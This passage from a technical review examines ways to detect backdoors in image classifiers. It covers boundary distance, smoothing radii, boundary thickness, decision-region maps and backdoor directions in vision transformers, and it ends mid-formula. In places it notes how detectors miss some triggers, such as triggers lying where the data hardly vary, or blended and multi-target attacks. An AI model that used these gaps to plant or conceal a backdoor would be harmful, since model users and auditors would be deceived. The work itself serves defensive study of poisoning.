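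Random noise doesn't necessarily rule out small triggers. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each colour value adds a spread of 0.03 along every direction, so no direction is flat any more and an arbitrarily small trigger can't work. But a trigger five times as long as that spread has an L2 size of only 0.15, about a tenth of the size of the noise itself, and a network could in principle detect it.

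Blurring, heavy compression and photographing a printed picture do more damage because they remove fine detail, where natural images vary least. A sticker used as a trigger on a road sign has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so its pattern must lie in coarse shapes and colours. Natural images vary a great deal in these, and the network has to learn the pattern as it would any other object. Such a backdoor needn't leave clean images any closer to the decision boundary, and an analyst who looks only for small perturbations could miss it.

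## Measuring the distance and thickness of a decision boundary

A planted direction brings the decision boundary close to clean images. To measure how close, an analyst can search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, or add random noise to an image many times and compute a radius from the model's predictions. Boundary thickness instead measures how gradually the class probabilities change across the boundary. All of these values can be small in a clean model too, so the analyst needs something to compare them with.

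### The smallest successful perturbation

PGD searches for an adversarial example within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. To measure distance with it, the analyst halves the limit if the search succeeds and doubles it if the search fails, then keeps narrowing the gap between the largest limit that failed and the smallest that worked. A binary search along the straight line back to the original image then shrinks the perturbation until the prediction is about to revert. The remaining length is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because a better search might find a closer point. If more random starts or a different attack keep lowering the result, the search is too weak and the analyst shouldn't use the result yet.

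Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, minimise the length directly. For an image $x$ of class $y$, their search minimises

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta,y)}+\kappa\|\delta\|_2$$

on the condition that some other class outscores $y$ and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. $L$ is the loss that PGD raises, and a binary search sets $\kappa$, the weight on length. They then repeat the search, requiring each new perturbation to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they have 50 directions for each image.

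They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images on two clean ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Their accuracy figures imply the following shares of images with a boundary within a given L2 distance, in the closest direction found and in the tenth:

| L2 distance | Ordinary, closest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, closest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
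|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

An L2 distance of 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about one step out of 255. So even in the ordinary network, which has no backdoor, most images have at least ten perpendicular directions in which a change too small to see crosses the decision boundary.

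The boundary also stays close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the perturbations and used binary search to find the boundary along each one. The distance grew smoothly but more and more slowly as they added dimensions, though for a few images the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either. They counted only crossings inside the valid pixel range, which left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network. The true average distance is therefore probably somewhat larger.

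A clean model is a useful reference if it resembles the suspect model. In a check with five random seeds on MNIST, the distance for a given image varied less between networks than distances varied between images within one network. Training method affected the distances far more than architecture did, so comparing an ordinarily trained suspect with an adversarially trained reference would make the suspect look abnormal whether or not it had a backdoor.

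Recording which class lies across the boundary also helps. Paiton and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the nearby classes were spread, with higher values meaning a more even spread. In the ordinary ResNet-50, entropy was 1.01 for cars and 1.79 for trucks, so one or two classes can make up most of the surroundings of car images even in a clean network. It would be more suspicious if the same class made up most of the surroundings of images from all nine other classes.

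Many programs clip pixel values to the valid range, which changes the direction of the perturbation and can spoil measurements made along several directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked an earlier method on 100 MNIST images, they found that no pair of its supposedly perpendicular vectors remained perpendicular after clipping. An analyst who clips may therefore count the same direction across the boundary several times.

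### A radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the search with a vote. The analyst adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an image, asks the model for a class, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier's prediction is the class that wins the vote. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 size below

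$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)=2$. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these two probabilities alone. Most people use a simpler version, $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which assumes the worst case, where the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

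*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) lists the usual settings. The procedure draws 100,000 noisy copies of the image and counts how many the network assigns to the most common class. It then computes a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is above 0.5, the procedure uses it in the formula for the radius. Otherwise, it abstains. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a bound of 0.99, the radius is $0.25\times2.33=0.58$.

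The number of copies limits the largest radius the method can measure. If all 100,000 votes agree, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 in this example. With only 1,000 copies, the radius can't exceed $2.5\sigma$. If every image in a set has exactly the maximum radius, the analyst should increase the noise or the number of copies.

For a linear classifier, the radius equals the true distance $d$. Noise changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, so the input keeps its class with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, and applying the formula to this probability recovers $d$. The two-dimensional classifier from the section on boundary tilting starts with weights $w=(1,0)$. With $\sigma=1$, 97.7% of noisy copies of the input $(2,0)$ keep its class, which gives a radius of 2. After the tilt with $k=10$, the weights are $(1,10)$, the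 share drops to 57.9%, and the radius drops to 0.2. The analyst can see the tilt clearly from class labels alone.

This measurement is less reliable for deep networks. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) makes explicit, and the original network may have an adversarial example much closer to the image. A thin region of another class beside the image can contain an adversarial example but include hardly any of the noisy copies. The opposite error is also common, because a network that has never seen noisy images may misclassify them for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. People who want a guarantee avoid this by training the network on noisy images first, but an analyst who did that would be measuring a different model from the one under suspicion.

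Noise is also a poor way to find a patch. The white 3-by-3 patch described earlier has an L2 size of 5.2. Suppose the network reacts once an image moves half that distance towards the patch. With $\sigma=0.25$, that point is more than ten standard deviations away, and none of the 100,000 copies will reach it. Reaching it would take a $\sigma$ of about 0.7, which is enough to obscure an image whose values run from 0 to 1.

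### The thickness integral

The distance to the boundary depends only on which class wins at each point. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that also uses the probabilities:

$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\|x_s-x_r\|_2\int_0^1\mathbf{1}\big\{\alpha<g_{ij}(x(t))<\beta\big\}\,dt\right]$$

Here $\Theta$ is the thickness, and $x_r$ and $x_s$ are the ends of a line segment. $P$ is the rule for choosing the ends, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over segments chosen by that rule. The point $x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$ moves along the segment from $x_s$ to $x_r$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The model predicts class $i$ at $x_r$ and class $j$ at $x_s$, and $g_{ij}(x)=p_i(x)-p_j(x)$ is the difference between their probabilities at $x$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 where the condition inside holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral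 is the fraction of the segment where $g_{ij}$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Multiplying this fraction by the segment's length gives a distance.

In their main experiments Yang and colleagues used $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.75$. With two classes, that covers the stretch from a tie to a probability of 87.5% for class $i$. They computed thickness as follows:

1. Pick a random training image $x_r$ and a random class other than the one the model predicts for it.
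2. Run targeted PGD towards that class for 20 steps, with an L2 limit of 1.0 and a step size of 0.2. The result is $x_s$.
3. Evaluate the model at 128 evenly spaced points between $x_r$ and $x_s$, and add up the length of the parts where the difference is between 0 and 0.75.
4. Average over 320 images.

The reported thickness values were measured on normalised images, whose colour values have been divided by their standard deviation of about 0.2. This makes the thickness values about five times as large as on the 0-to-1 scale, so values from two models are comparable only if both use the same scale. If the PGD limit is too small, the segment ends before it has crossed the whole transition, and the measured thickness is too low. An analyst can check for this by repeating the measurement with a larger limit.

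### How thickness relates to the margin

The margin is the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary, and it is a special case of thickness in which $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$, and $x_s$ is the boundary point closest to $x_r$. Between the two points, class $i$ has a higher probability than class $j$ but never a probability of exactly 1, so the difference between the two probabilities stays between 0 and 1 along the segment. The integral is therefore 1, and the bracketed expression equals the length of the segment. Taking the minimum over all images and classes, instead of the average used in the usual definition, gives the margin.

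For a linear classifier with two classes, the integral has a closed form. A score of $s$ corresponds to a probability difference of $2/(1+e^{-s})-1$, which is 0 when $s=0$ and 0.75 when $s=\ln 7\approx1.95$. Moving straight towards the boundary changes the score by $\|w\|_2$ per unit of distance, so

$$\Theta=\frac{1.95}{\|w\|_2}$$

### Which segments reveal the tilt

The result depends heavily on $P$, as the tilted classifier shows. On a segment between two natural inputs, from $(2,0)$ to $(-2,0)$, the tilt doesn't change the scores, so the score is the horizontal coordinate. It falls from 1.95 to 0 over a distance of 1.95, which is 49% of the segment's length of 4. The original classifier gives the same result, so measuring along this segment doesn't reveal the backdoor.

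From $(2,0)$, the adversarial direction leads straight towards the tilted boundary. The score falls by $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$ per unit of distance in this direction, so the same transition takes a distance of only $1.95/10.05=0.19$. The original classifier's thickness in its own adversarial direction is 1.95. Measuring thickness between pairs of real images therefore reveals nothing about this backdoor, but measuring it between images and their adversarial examples shows that the boundary is about a tenth as thick as the original classifier's.

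Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in clean networks. They also measured thickness between random pairs of training images, which takes less compute because it needs no PGD, and all the values were much larger than in the adversarial direction. They attributed this to tilting, because segments between images cross the boundary at a slant and so travel farther through a thin layer. Such a segment can also cross the boundary several times, which adds to the measured thickness even though every extra crossing is another weak spot.

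They also measured the tilt directly. They took the line joining two images of different classes, computed the cosine of the angle between that line and the gradient of $g_{ij}$ at a random point on it, and averaged the results. In the toy example, the cosine is 1 for the original classifier and $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.1$ for the tilted one. Among their adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries had higher cosines.

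### Thin boundaries without a backdoor

Multiplying the original classifier's weights by ten gives $w=(10,0)$. Every score grows tenfold, so the model is more confident, but the boundary does not move and no prediction changes. The boundary's thickness falls to $1.95/10=0.19$, the same as for the backdoored classifier.

| Measurement | Original, $(1,0)$ | Scaled, $(10,0)$ | Tilted, $(1,10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
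| Distance from $(2,0)$ to the boundary | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Smoothing radius at $(2,0)$ | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Thickness between real inputs | 1.95 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| Thickness in the adversarial direction | 1.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Real training often changes confidence. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the boundary became thinner when they trained without a penalty on large weights, and thinner again each time they lowered the learning rate, a routine step. So a thin boundary alone is not a sign of poisoning. The ratio between the two thicknesses is more informative because scaling cancels out. It is 1 for the original and scaled classifiers and 10 for the tilted one. But clean networks also have a high ratio, so the analyst still needs a clean reference model or a comparison between classes.

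A thick boundary is better evidence about tilt than a thin one, at least for linear models. If the toy classifier keeps its horizontal weight of 1 and has a thickness of 1, then $\|w\|_2=1.95$ and the tilt $k$ is at most 1.67. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if every training point must score at least 1 on the correct side, smaller weights leave less room for the boundary to tilt away from the maximum-margin position. Their proof scales up the weights of a tilted classifier, so it limits how far a boundary could tilt but doesn't show that a thin boundary is tilted.

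### Thickness and robustness

Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 without a weight penalty, with the standard penalty, and with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Mixup produced the thickest boundaries, and training without a penalty produced the thinnest. Accuracy under 15 kinds of image corruption followed the same order.

Yang and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially and varied five things, one at a time: the learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, early stopping, and cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The average distance to the boundary didn't separate the better networks from the worse ones. The minimum distance was even less useful, because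 every network has a few images that lie almost on the boundary. Thickness abruptly stopped tracking robustness when they raised $\beta$ from 0.9 to 1, so $\beta$ doesn't have to be exactly 0.75, but a value close to 1 would be a mistake.

This is good evidence that thickness correlates with robustness among similar networks, but a thick boundary isn't necessarily safe. The mixup networks had thicker boundaries than ordinary ones, yet a ResNet-18 trained with mixup classified only 2.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. A variant that also mixes in images of pure noise thickened the boundary further and raised this to 11.7%, while accuracy on clean images dropped from 96.0% to 94.4%. A stronger attack might well have lowered both accuracies under attack.

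Yang and colleagues also repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations from networks with different boundary thicknesses. The thicker the source network's boundary, the less the new network learned from the perturbations. Lower accuracy in the source network alone doesn't explain this, since the new network learned the most from the perturbations of the network trained without a weight penalty, which had lower clean accuracy (91.8%) than the ones with standard training (94.3%) and mixup (93.8%).

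### Comparing classes

Yang and colleagues did not test backdoored models, and there is no well-known measurement of boundary thickness on such models. The idea that boundary thickness could help find backdoors is therefore an inference from its definition and from related measurements.

An analyst who uses boundary thickness to look for a backdoor should run PGD towards one class at a time, starting from images of all the other classes, and compare the results. The standard procedure chooses the target class at random, which can hide a backdoor in the average. Suppose a ten-class model has a thickness of 1 towards nine classes and 0.1 towards the backdoor's target class. The average is 0.91, and a drop of 9% could come from almost any change in training. Scaling all the weights thins the boundary towards every class, so a boundary that is much thinner towards one class than towards the rest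 is harder to explain without a backdoor.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) does this with distance. For each class $k$, the method finds the smallest perturbation $s_k$ of the network's internal activations that leads to that class. Backdoor training tends to pull the target class's boundary towards the clean data, so this class should need the shortest perturbation. The method converts each length to a standard score,

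$$z_k=\frac{\|s_k\|_2-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of the lengths over all classes, and it flags a class whose score falls below a threshold that depends on the dataset.

Suppose the ten lengths are 5.0, 4.6, 5.3, 4.9, 5.1, 4.8, 5.2, 4.7, 5.4 and 2.0. Their mean is 4.7 and their standard deviation is 0.93, so the last class scores $-2.9$ and the next lowest scores $-0.1$. With ten classes, no score can fall below $-3$, however extreme the outlier, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation. With 100 classes, the limit is about $-10$. A threshold that works on CIFAR-100 could therefore be impossible to reach on CIFAR-10. Several target classes are also harder to detect than one. If half the classes have the same short distance and the other half have the same long one, the short ones all score $-1$.

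### Maps of the decision regions

Measuring thickness requires the model's output probabilities, and finding adversarial examples is much easier with access to its weights. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the predicted class. It takes three clean images, which define a plane through the space of all images, and extends the plane beyond them by a factor of five. It then uses the model to classify a grid of 100 by 100 points on the plane and colours each point by its predicted class. Twenty such maps require 60 clean images and 200,000 queries.

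On a typical clean model, the regions around the three images are large. On many backdoored models, these regions are smaller and the target class surrounds them, sometimes filling 80% to 90% of the map. Su and colleagues suggest that the backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class, and cite earlier work that found triggered images farther from the boundary than clean ones.

They turn the maps into two scores. The area score is the share of the map that belongs to the classes of the three clean images. The entropy score measures how evenly the classes divide the map. If class $m$ covers a share $q_m$, it is

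$$-\frac{1}{9}\ln\sum_m q_m^{10}$$

Because of the tenth power, the score depends almost entirely on the largest region. A map with ten equal regions scores 2.3, while a map with one class covering 80% scores 0.25. A low value of either score is suspicious, and the class with the largest region is the suspected target.

To test this, Su and colleagues trained 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models for each of seven attacks, and repeated this for four combinations of dataset and network. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random backdoored model looks more suspicious than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each entry shows the average over the seven attacks, with the worst result in brackets.

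| Dataset and network | Neural Cleanse | Entropy score | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 0.768 (0.535) | 0.890 (0.740) | 0.892 (0.747) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), MobileNet-V3 | 0.890 (0.661) | 0.985 (0.942) | 0.978 (0.902) |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | 0.874 (0.700) | 0.911 (0.746) | 0.980 (0.900) |
| ImageNet-10 (ten ImageNet classes), ViT-B-16 | 0.872 (0.683) | 0.879 (0.725) | 0.944 (0.878) |

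The maps outperform Neural Cleanse on average in every row, with far less access. They take about 36 seconds for a CIFAR-100 model, compared with 40 minutes for Neural Cleanse, which runs a separate optimisation for each class.

One of the seven attacks, LIRA, slightly inflates the results. Its models were only 64.8% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 15.8% on CIFAR-100 and 12.9% on the traffic signs, compared with 92.5%, 71.2% and 90.4% for the clean models. Accuracy this low would reveal a problem even without a map. Excluding LIRA lowers the area score's average on CIFAR-10 from 0.892 to 0.874 and hardly changes the other averages.

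An analyst needs a threshold to decide whether a single model is backdoored. Su and colleagues set thresholds using a small set of models they knew to be clean or backdoored, then classified ready-made models from BackdoorBench. They report accuracies of 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on the traffic signs and 100% on CIFAR-100. Since 93.75% is 15 out of 16, these figures are probably based on very few models. The threshold for the area score was 0.184 on CIFAR-10 but 0.040 on CIFAR-100, so an analyst can't reuse it across datasets and needs comparable clean models to set it.

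The maps miss some attacks. Blended triggers evade the entropy score. WaNet makes the clean images' regions larger than in a clean model, the reverse of the usual effect, so a test for small regions alone does not detect it. Most of the models had a poisoning rate of 10%, and detection was worse at 1%. When the attacker sent each of the ten classes to a different target, no single class dominated the map, and the AUROC fell to 0.423 for the entropy score and 0.746 for the area score.

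The tilted classifier suggests another way the maps could miss a backdoor. A plane through three clean images contains only directions in which clean images differ. If a trigger lies in a direction where they don't differ, the plane doesn't include that direction, and the maps of the clean and backdoored models are identical. Thickness between real inputs missed the tilt for the same reason. Trained backdoors seem to affect other directions too, since the maps had an AUROC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against SSBA, whose triggers are invisible and differ from image to image. But Su and colleagues didn't test a trigger built to lie where the data hardly vary, and an attacker who knew about the maps would have good reason to try one.

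Going so far beyond the three images also produces pixel values below 0 and above 1, which an ordinary image file can't store. If a web service accepts only such files, the analyst has to clip the values, and the clipped images no longer all lie on the plane. The analyst could stay within the valid range, but Su and colleagues found that some attacks, including BPP and TrojanNN, showed up only over a larger area.

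## Where adversarial perturbations lead in a backdoored model

If a backdoor has pulled the target class's boundary towards clean images, an untargeted search that starts from a clean image should end in that class more often than in the others. This gives the analyst a test that doesn't require the trigger. The published results conflict, though, and several lack a comparison with clean models.

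### Counting the resulting classes

The test needs the model's weights and at least a few hundred clean images spread over all classes:

1. Keep the images that the model classifies correctly.
2. Run untargeted PGD on each one, usually with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.
3. For each class, compute the share of images from other classes that ended up in it.
4. Repeat this on a clean model with similar training and compare the shares.

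With ten classes, if the perturbed images were spread evenly, each class would receive 11.1% of the images from the other nine. With 1,000 such images, that share would vary by about one percentage point by chance, so a share of 40% can't be luck. The network could still be biased toward that class without a backdoor, which is why the last step is needed.

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran this comparison on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A clean network's misclassifications were spread about evenly across the wrong classes. Networks with a WaNet backdoor classified more than 40% of the perturbed images as the target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the comparison and concluded that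 this link between adversarial perturbations and the target class exists for every type of backdoor attack.

Mu and colleagues also compared internal activations. After they planted a backdoor, the activations of perturbed images became much more like those of triggered images. They suggest that poisoning creates neurons that respond to the trigger, and that PGD activates these neurons because doing so easily raises the loss. But some of the similarity follows from the shared prediction, since images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar activations near its output.

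They support this account with a proof for linear classifiers poisoned with a constant pattern. It gives a lower bound on how much of the adversarial perturbation's length lies along the trigger. The bound rises with the trigger's strength and with the margin of the clean data, but it never exceeds

$$\frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}}\approx0.38$$

A random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would typically have about 0.02 of its length along the trigger, so 0.38 is well above chance. But that still leaves an angle of 67 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they look alike. The proof also applies only when the gradient is the same for every input, as in the tilted classifier.

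### Results that disagree

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, repeated the test on a different kind of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and passes information between them. They took backdoored models from BackdoorBench, all with class 0 as the target (airplanes in CIFAR-10), and ran five PGD steps with a limit of 8/255 on 3,200 test images per model. At a poisoning rate of 10%, their counts give these shares for the target class:

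| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6% | 7.6% | – |
| TrojanNN (a patch computed from a clean model) | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended | 19.5% | 0.2% | – |
| SSBA (invisible, differs per image) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| WaNet | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| BPP (slightly fewer colour levels) | 20.5% | 41.5% | – |
| Even spread over the wrong classes | 11.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

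The CIFAR-10 result for WaNet is close to what Mu and colleagues found. The other five triggers all sent between 16% and 21% of images to the target class, airplane, although they range from a visible patch to an invisible pattern. That similarity suggests these transformers favour airplanes even without a backdoor, but Karayalçin and colleagues report no clean transformer for comparison. On CIFAR-100, only BPP sent a large share of images to the target class. BadNets and WaNet sent more there than an even spread across classes would, but other classes in those models received similar shares.

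Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10. They ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD, with the same limit, on ResNet-18 networks backdoored with BadNets, Blended, WaNet and input-dependent triggers. The perturbed images were classified as the backdoor's target class less often than as most other classes, and with WaNet only 1.03% of them were. They concluded that untargeted PGD crosses the nearest boundary, which for most images isn't the target class's boundary.

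The attack settings don't differ enough to explain a gap between 38% and 1%. Both groups used the same perturbation limit, and the main known difference is that one used 5 steps and the other 20. Extra steps keep raising the loss after the prediction has changed, so an image can pass through one wrong class and end in another, but it would be surprising if this left almost no images in the target class.

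The number of classes can't explain a conflict within CIFAR-10 either, but it does affect how to read the drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Although the BadNets share fell from 19.6% to 7.6%, it rose from 1.8 to 7.5 times what an even spread would give. A cutoff such as 40% therefore doesn't transfer between datasets, and an analyst should compare the suspected class with the other classes and with a clean model.

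Model quality is a better candidate explanation. Abad and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks were only about 79% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and their WaNet trigger succeeded on only 60% of images. A backdoor that the network has only partly learned may not bring the target class much closer. The transformer results fit this explanation, since the WaNet share fell to 11.4%, an even spread, when the poisoning rate was 1%. But the BadNets trigger in the ResNet-18 succeeded on 97% of images, and PGD perturbations still didn't lead to its target class more often than to other classes.

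For BadNets, the type of trigger matters more. Its white patch changes some pixels by far more than the 8/255 limit, so the search can't reproduce it. WaNet and BPP make small changes that the search can imitate. This explanation fits the transformer results fairly well, but contradicts the claim by Niu and colleagues that the link holds for every attack.

Individual models also vary a lot. With BPP on CIFAR-10, the target class received 20.5% of images at a poisoning rate of 10% and 59.3% at a rate of 5%, each measured on a single model. Until someone runs the same attack on all of these networks and on matching clean ones, a high share is a reason to examine that class more closely, but we can conclude very little from a low share.

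### The backdoor direction

Comparing activations properly requires a measure of what the trigger does inside the network. The backdoor direction is the average change in a layer's activations when someone adds the trigger. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$ and $T(x)$ is the triggered image, then over $n$ images

$$r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(a(T(x_i))-a(x_i)\big)$$

The vector $r$ is the average change in a layer's activations when the trigger is added, which equals the mean activation of the triggered images minus the mean activation of the clean ones. Suppose a layer has two activations, and two clean images give $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$ while their triggered versions give $(4,5)$ and $(6,6)$. The changes are $(3,3)$ and $(3,5)$, so $r=(3,4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length of 5 gives the unit vector $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$.

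To check whether this direction causes the backdoor behaviour, Karayalçin and colleagues removed it from the weights. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so they edited every matrix $W$ that writes to that total:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

After this change, no layer's output can have a component along $\hat r$. In the example, an output of $(5,10)$ before the change has a component of $0.6\times5+0.8\times10=11$ along $\hat r$. Subtracting $11\hat r$ leaves $(-1.6,1.2)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$.

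They report averages for the 33 models in which the original trigger succeeded at least 90% of the time:

| Dataset | Models | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Triggered images given their true class, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 2.3% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 2.6% → 51.4% |
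| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 0.8% → 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% → 6.7% | 82.8% → 82.0% | 2.1% → 64.7% |

Only the Blended attack on CIFAR-100 survived, and at a poisoning rate of 5%, its success rate still fell from 99.5% to 53.9%. In a second experiment, Karayalçin and colleagues changed the activations at one layer instead of the weights. Adding $r$ at every patch made the model classify 93.7% of clean images as the target class, and subtracting it returned 53.8% of triggered images to their true class.

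This is good evidence that a single direction controls most of these backdoors. But the edit does more harm than the clean accuracy suggests. The appendix reports recall, apparently for the target class, and on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5% it fell from 73% to 38% for BPP and from 90% to 0% for TrojanNN. The edited TrojanNN model no longer recognised any image of its target class, which explains part of the fall in attack success. This barely affects overall accuracy because one class makes up only 1% of the test images.

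Abad and colleagues tested the direction in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, they moved the activations of the last layer before the classifier along $\hat r$, and measured progress as a fraction of the distance that the trigger moves each image. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at a fraction of 0.6 and nearly 100% at 1, so the direction leads to the target class. The removal experiment is more informative than this interpolation, because moving the activations of frogs by the average difference between frogs and trucks should make even a model without a backdoor classify them as trucks.

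An analyst can't compute the backdoor direction for an unknown trigger, because the calculation requires triggered images. Karayalçin and colleagues note this and don't offer the removal as a defence. They also tried to find traces of the direction in the weights alone. For each class, their scan measures how strongly the early layers write along the direction that the final classifier reads for that class. It flags the highest-scoring class if it leads the runner-up by more than three standard deviations of the other classes' scores. The scan takes about a minute and needs no images. It detected WaNet and BPP easily, was often borderline on SSBA and failed on patches such as TrojanNN.

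### Whether perturbations follow the backdoor direction

Researchers who know the trigger can check whether PGD uses the backdoor or reaches the target class some other way. Karayalçin and colleagues computed the cosine between the backdoor direction and the change in activations that each perturbation causes. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and $-1$ means they point in opposite directions. They used only the class token, an extra set of activations that collects information from all patches and determines the prediction.

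These are the average cosines on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 10%, for images that reached the target class and for images that didn't:

| Trigger | Images that reached the target | Layer 7, reached / did not | Layer 11, reached / did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 243 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.29 / −0.02 |
| TrojanNN | 22 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.00 |
| WaNet | 128 | 0.72 / −0.18 | 0.73 / −0.06 |
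| BPP | 1,327 | 0.84 / 0.21 | 0.87 / 0.12 |

With WaNet and BPP, the perturbations that reached the target class produced activations very similar to the trigger's by the middle of the network. With the two patches, the perturbations that reached the target class looked the same as the others at layer 7 and differed only near the output. Any perturbation that reaches the target class has to raise that class's score there, so the late difference isn't evidence that PGD used the backdoor.

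SSBA followed the WaNet pattern on Tiny-ImageNet, with cosines of 0.80 and 0.27 at layer 7. On CIFAR-100, only two images reached its target, which is too few to judge. On CIFAR-10, the groups had nearly identical cosines at layer 7 for BadNets, TrojanNN, Blended and SSBA. This supports the suspicion that most images reaching "airplane" in those models would have done so without a backdoor.

A cosine of large magnitude can be misleading on its own. In the first layer of the CIFAR-100 model backdoored with SSBA, the average cosine was $-0.59$ even though almost no perturbation reached the target class. One safeguard is to compare images that reached the target class with images that didn't.

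Karayalçin and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, starting from triggered images and using 15 PGD steps. On CIFAR-100, between 19% and 48% of these images returned to their original class, depending on the attack and poisoning rate, compared with about 1% if they had spread evenly across the classes. An analyst who has found a suspicious input could use this to guess its original class. The cosines were strongly negative in the later layers for all attacks, often below $-0.5$, whether or not the image returned to its original class.

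They take this as evidence that PGD has to undo the backdoor feature, which would explain why triggered images need more steps than clean ones to change class, as Yin and colleagues reported in 2025. That is plausible, but any attack that moves an image out of the target class must lower that class's score, and late in the network the backdoor direction largely consists of whatever raises that score. Ordinary adversarial examples in a clean model might also return to their original class under a second attack, so this test also needs a comparison with a clean model.

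### Aiming at the target class

Abad and colleagues also ran targeted PGD towards the backdoor's target class. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it nearly always succeeded for three of the four triggers:

| Trigger | Success of the planted trigger | Targeted PGD, 8/255 | Targeted PGD, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.3% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Blended | 84.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| WaNet | 60.3% | 99.1% | 100% |
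| Input-dependent | 88.3% | 22.3% | 93.6% |

Abad and colleagues read the high success rates as a sign that backdoor training makes such perturbations common. But they didn't run targeted PGD on their clean models as a control. They tested those models only with the planted triggers, which sent about 10% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class, the rate expected by chance. Targeted PGD would probably succeed about as often on a clean model, since Paiton and colleagues found boundaries very close to every image in a clean ResNet-50.

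The paper's figures also suggest that targeted PGD was measuring something other than the backdoor. It succeeded most often on the WaNet model, whose planted trigger was the weakest, and least often on the model with input-dependent triggers, whose planted trigger worked well. If PGD depended on the backdoor, we'd expect it to succeed more often when the backdoor was stronger.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that targeted PGD may take a route unrelated to the backdoor. They therefore built a feature-guided attack, which maximises

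$$\log p_t(x)+\beta\,\langle a(x),\hat r\rangle$$

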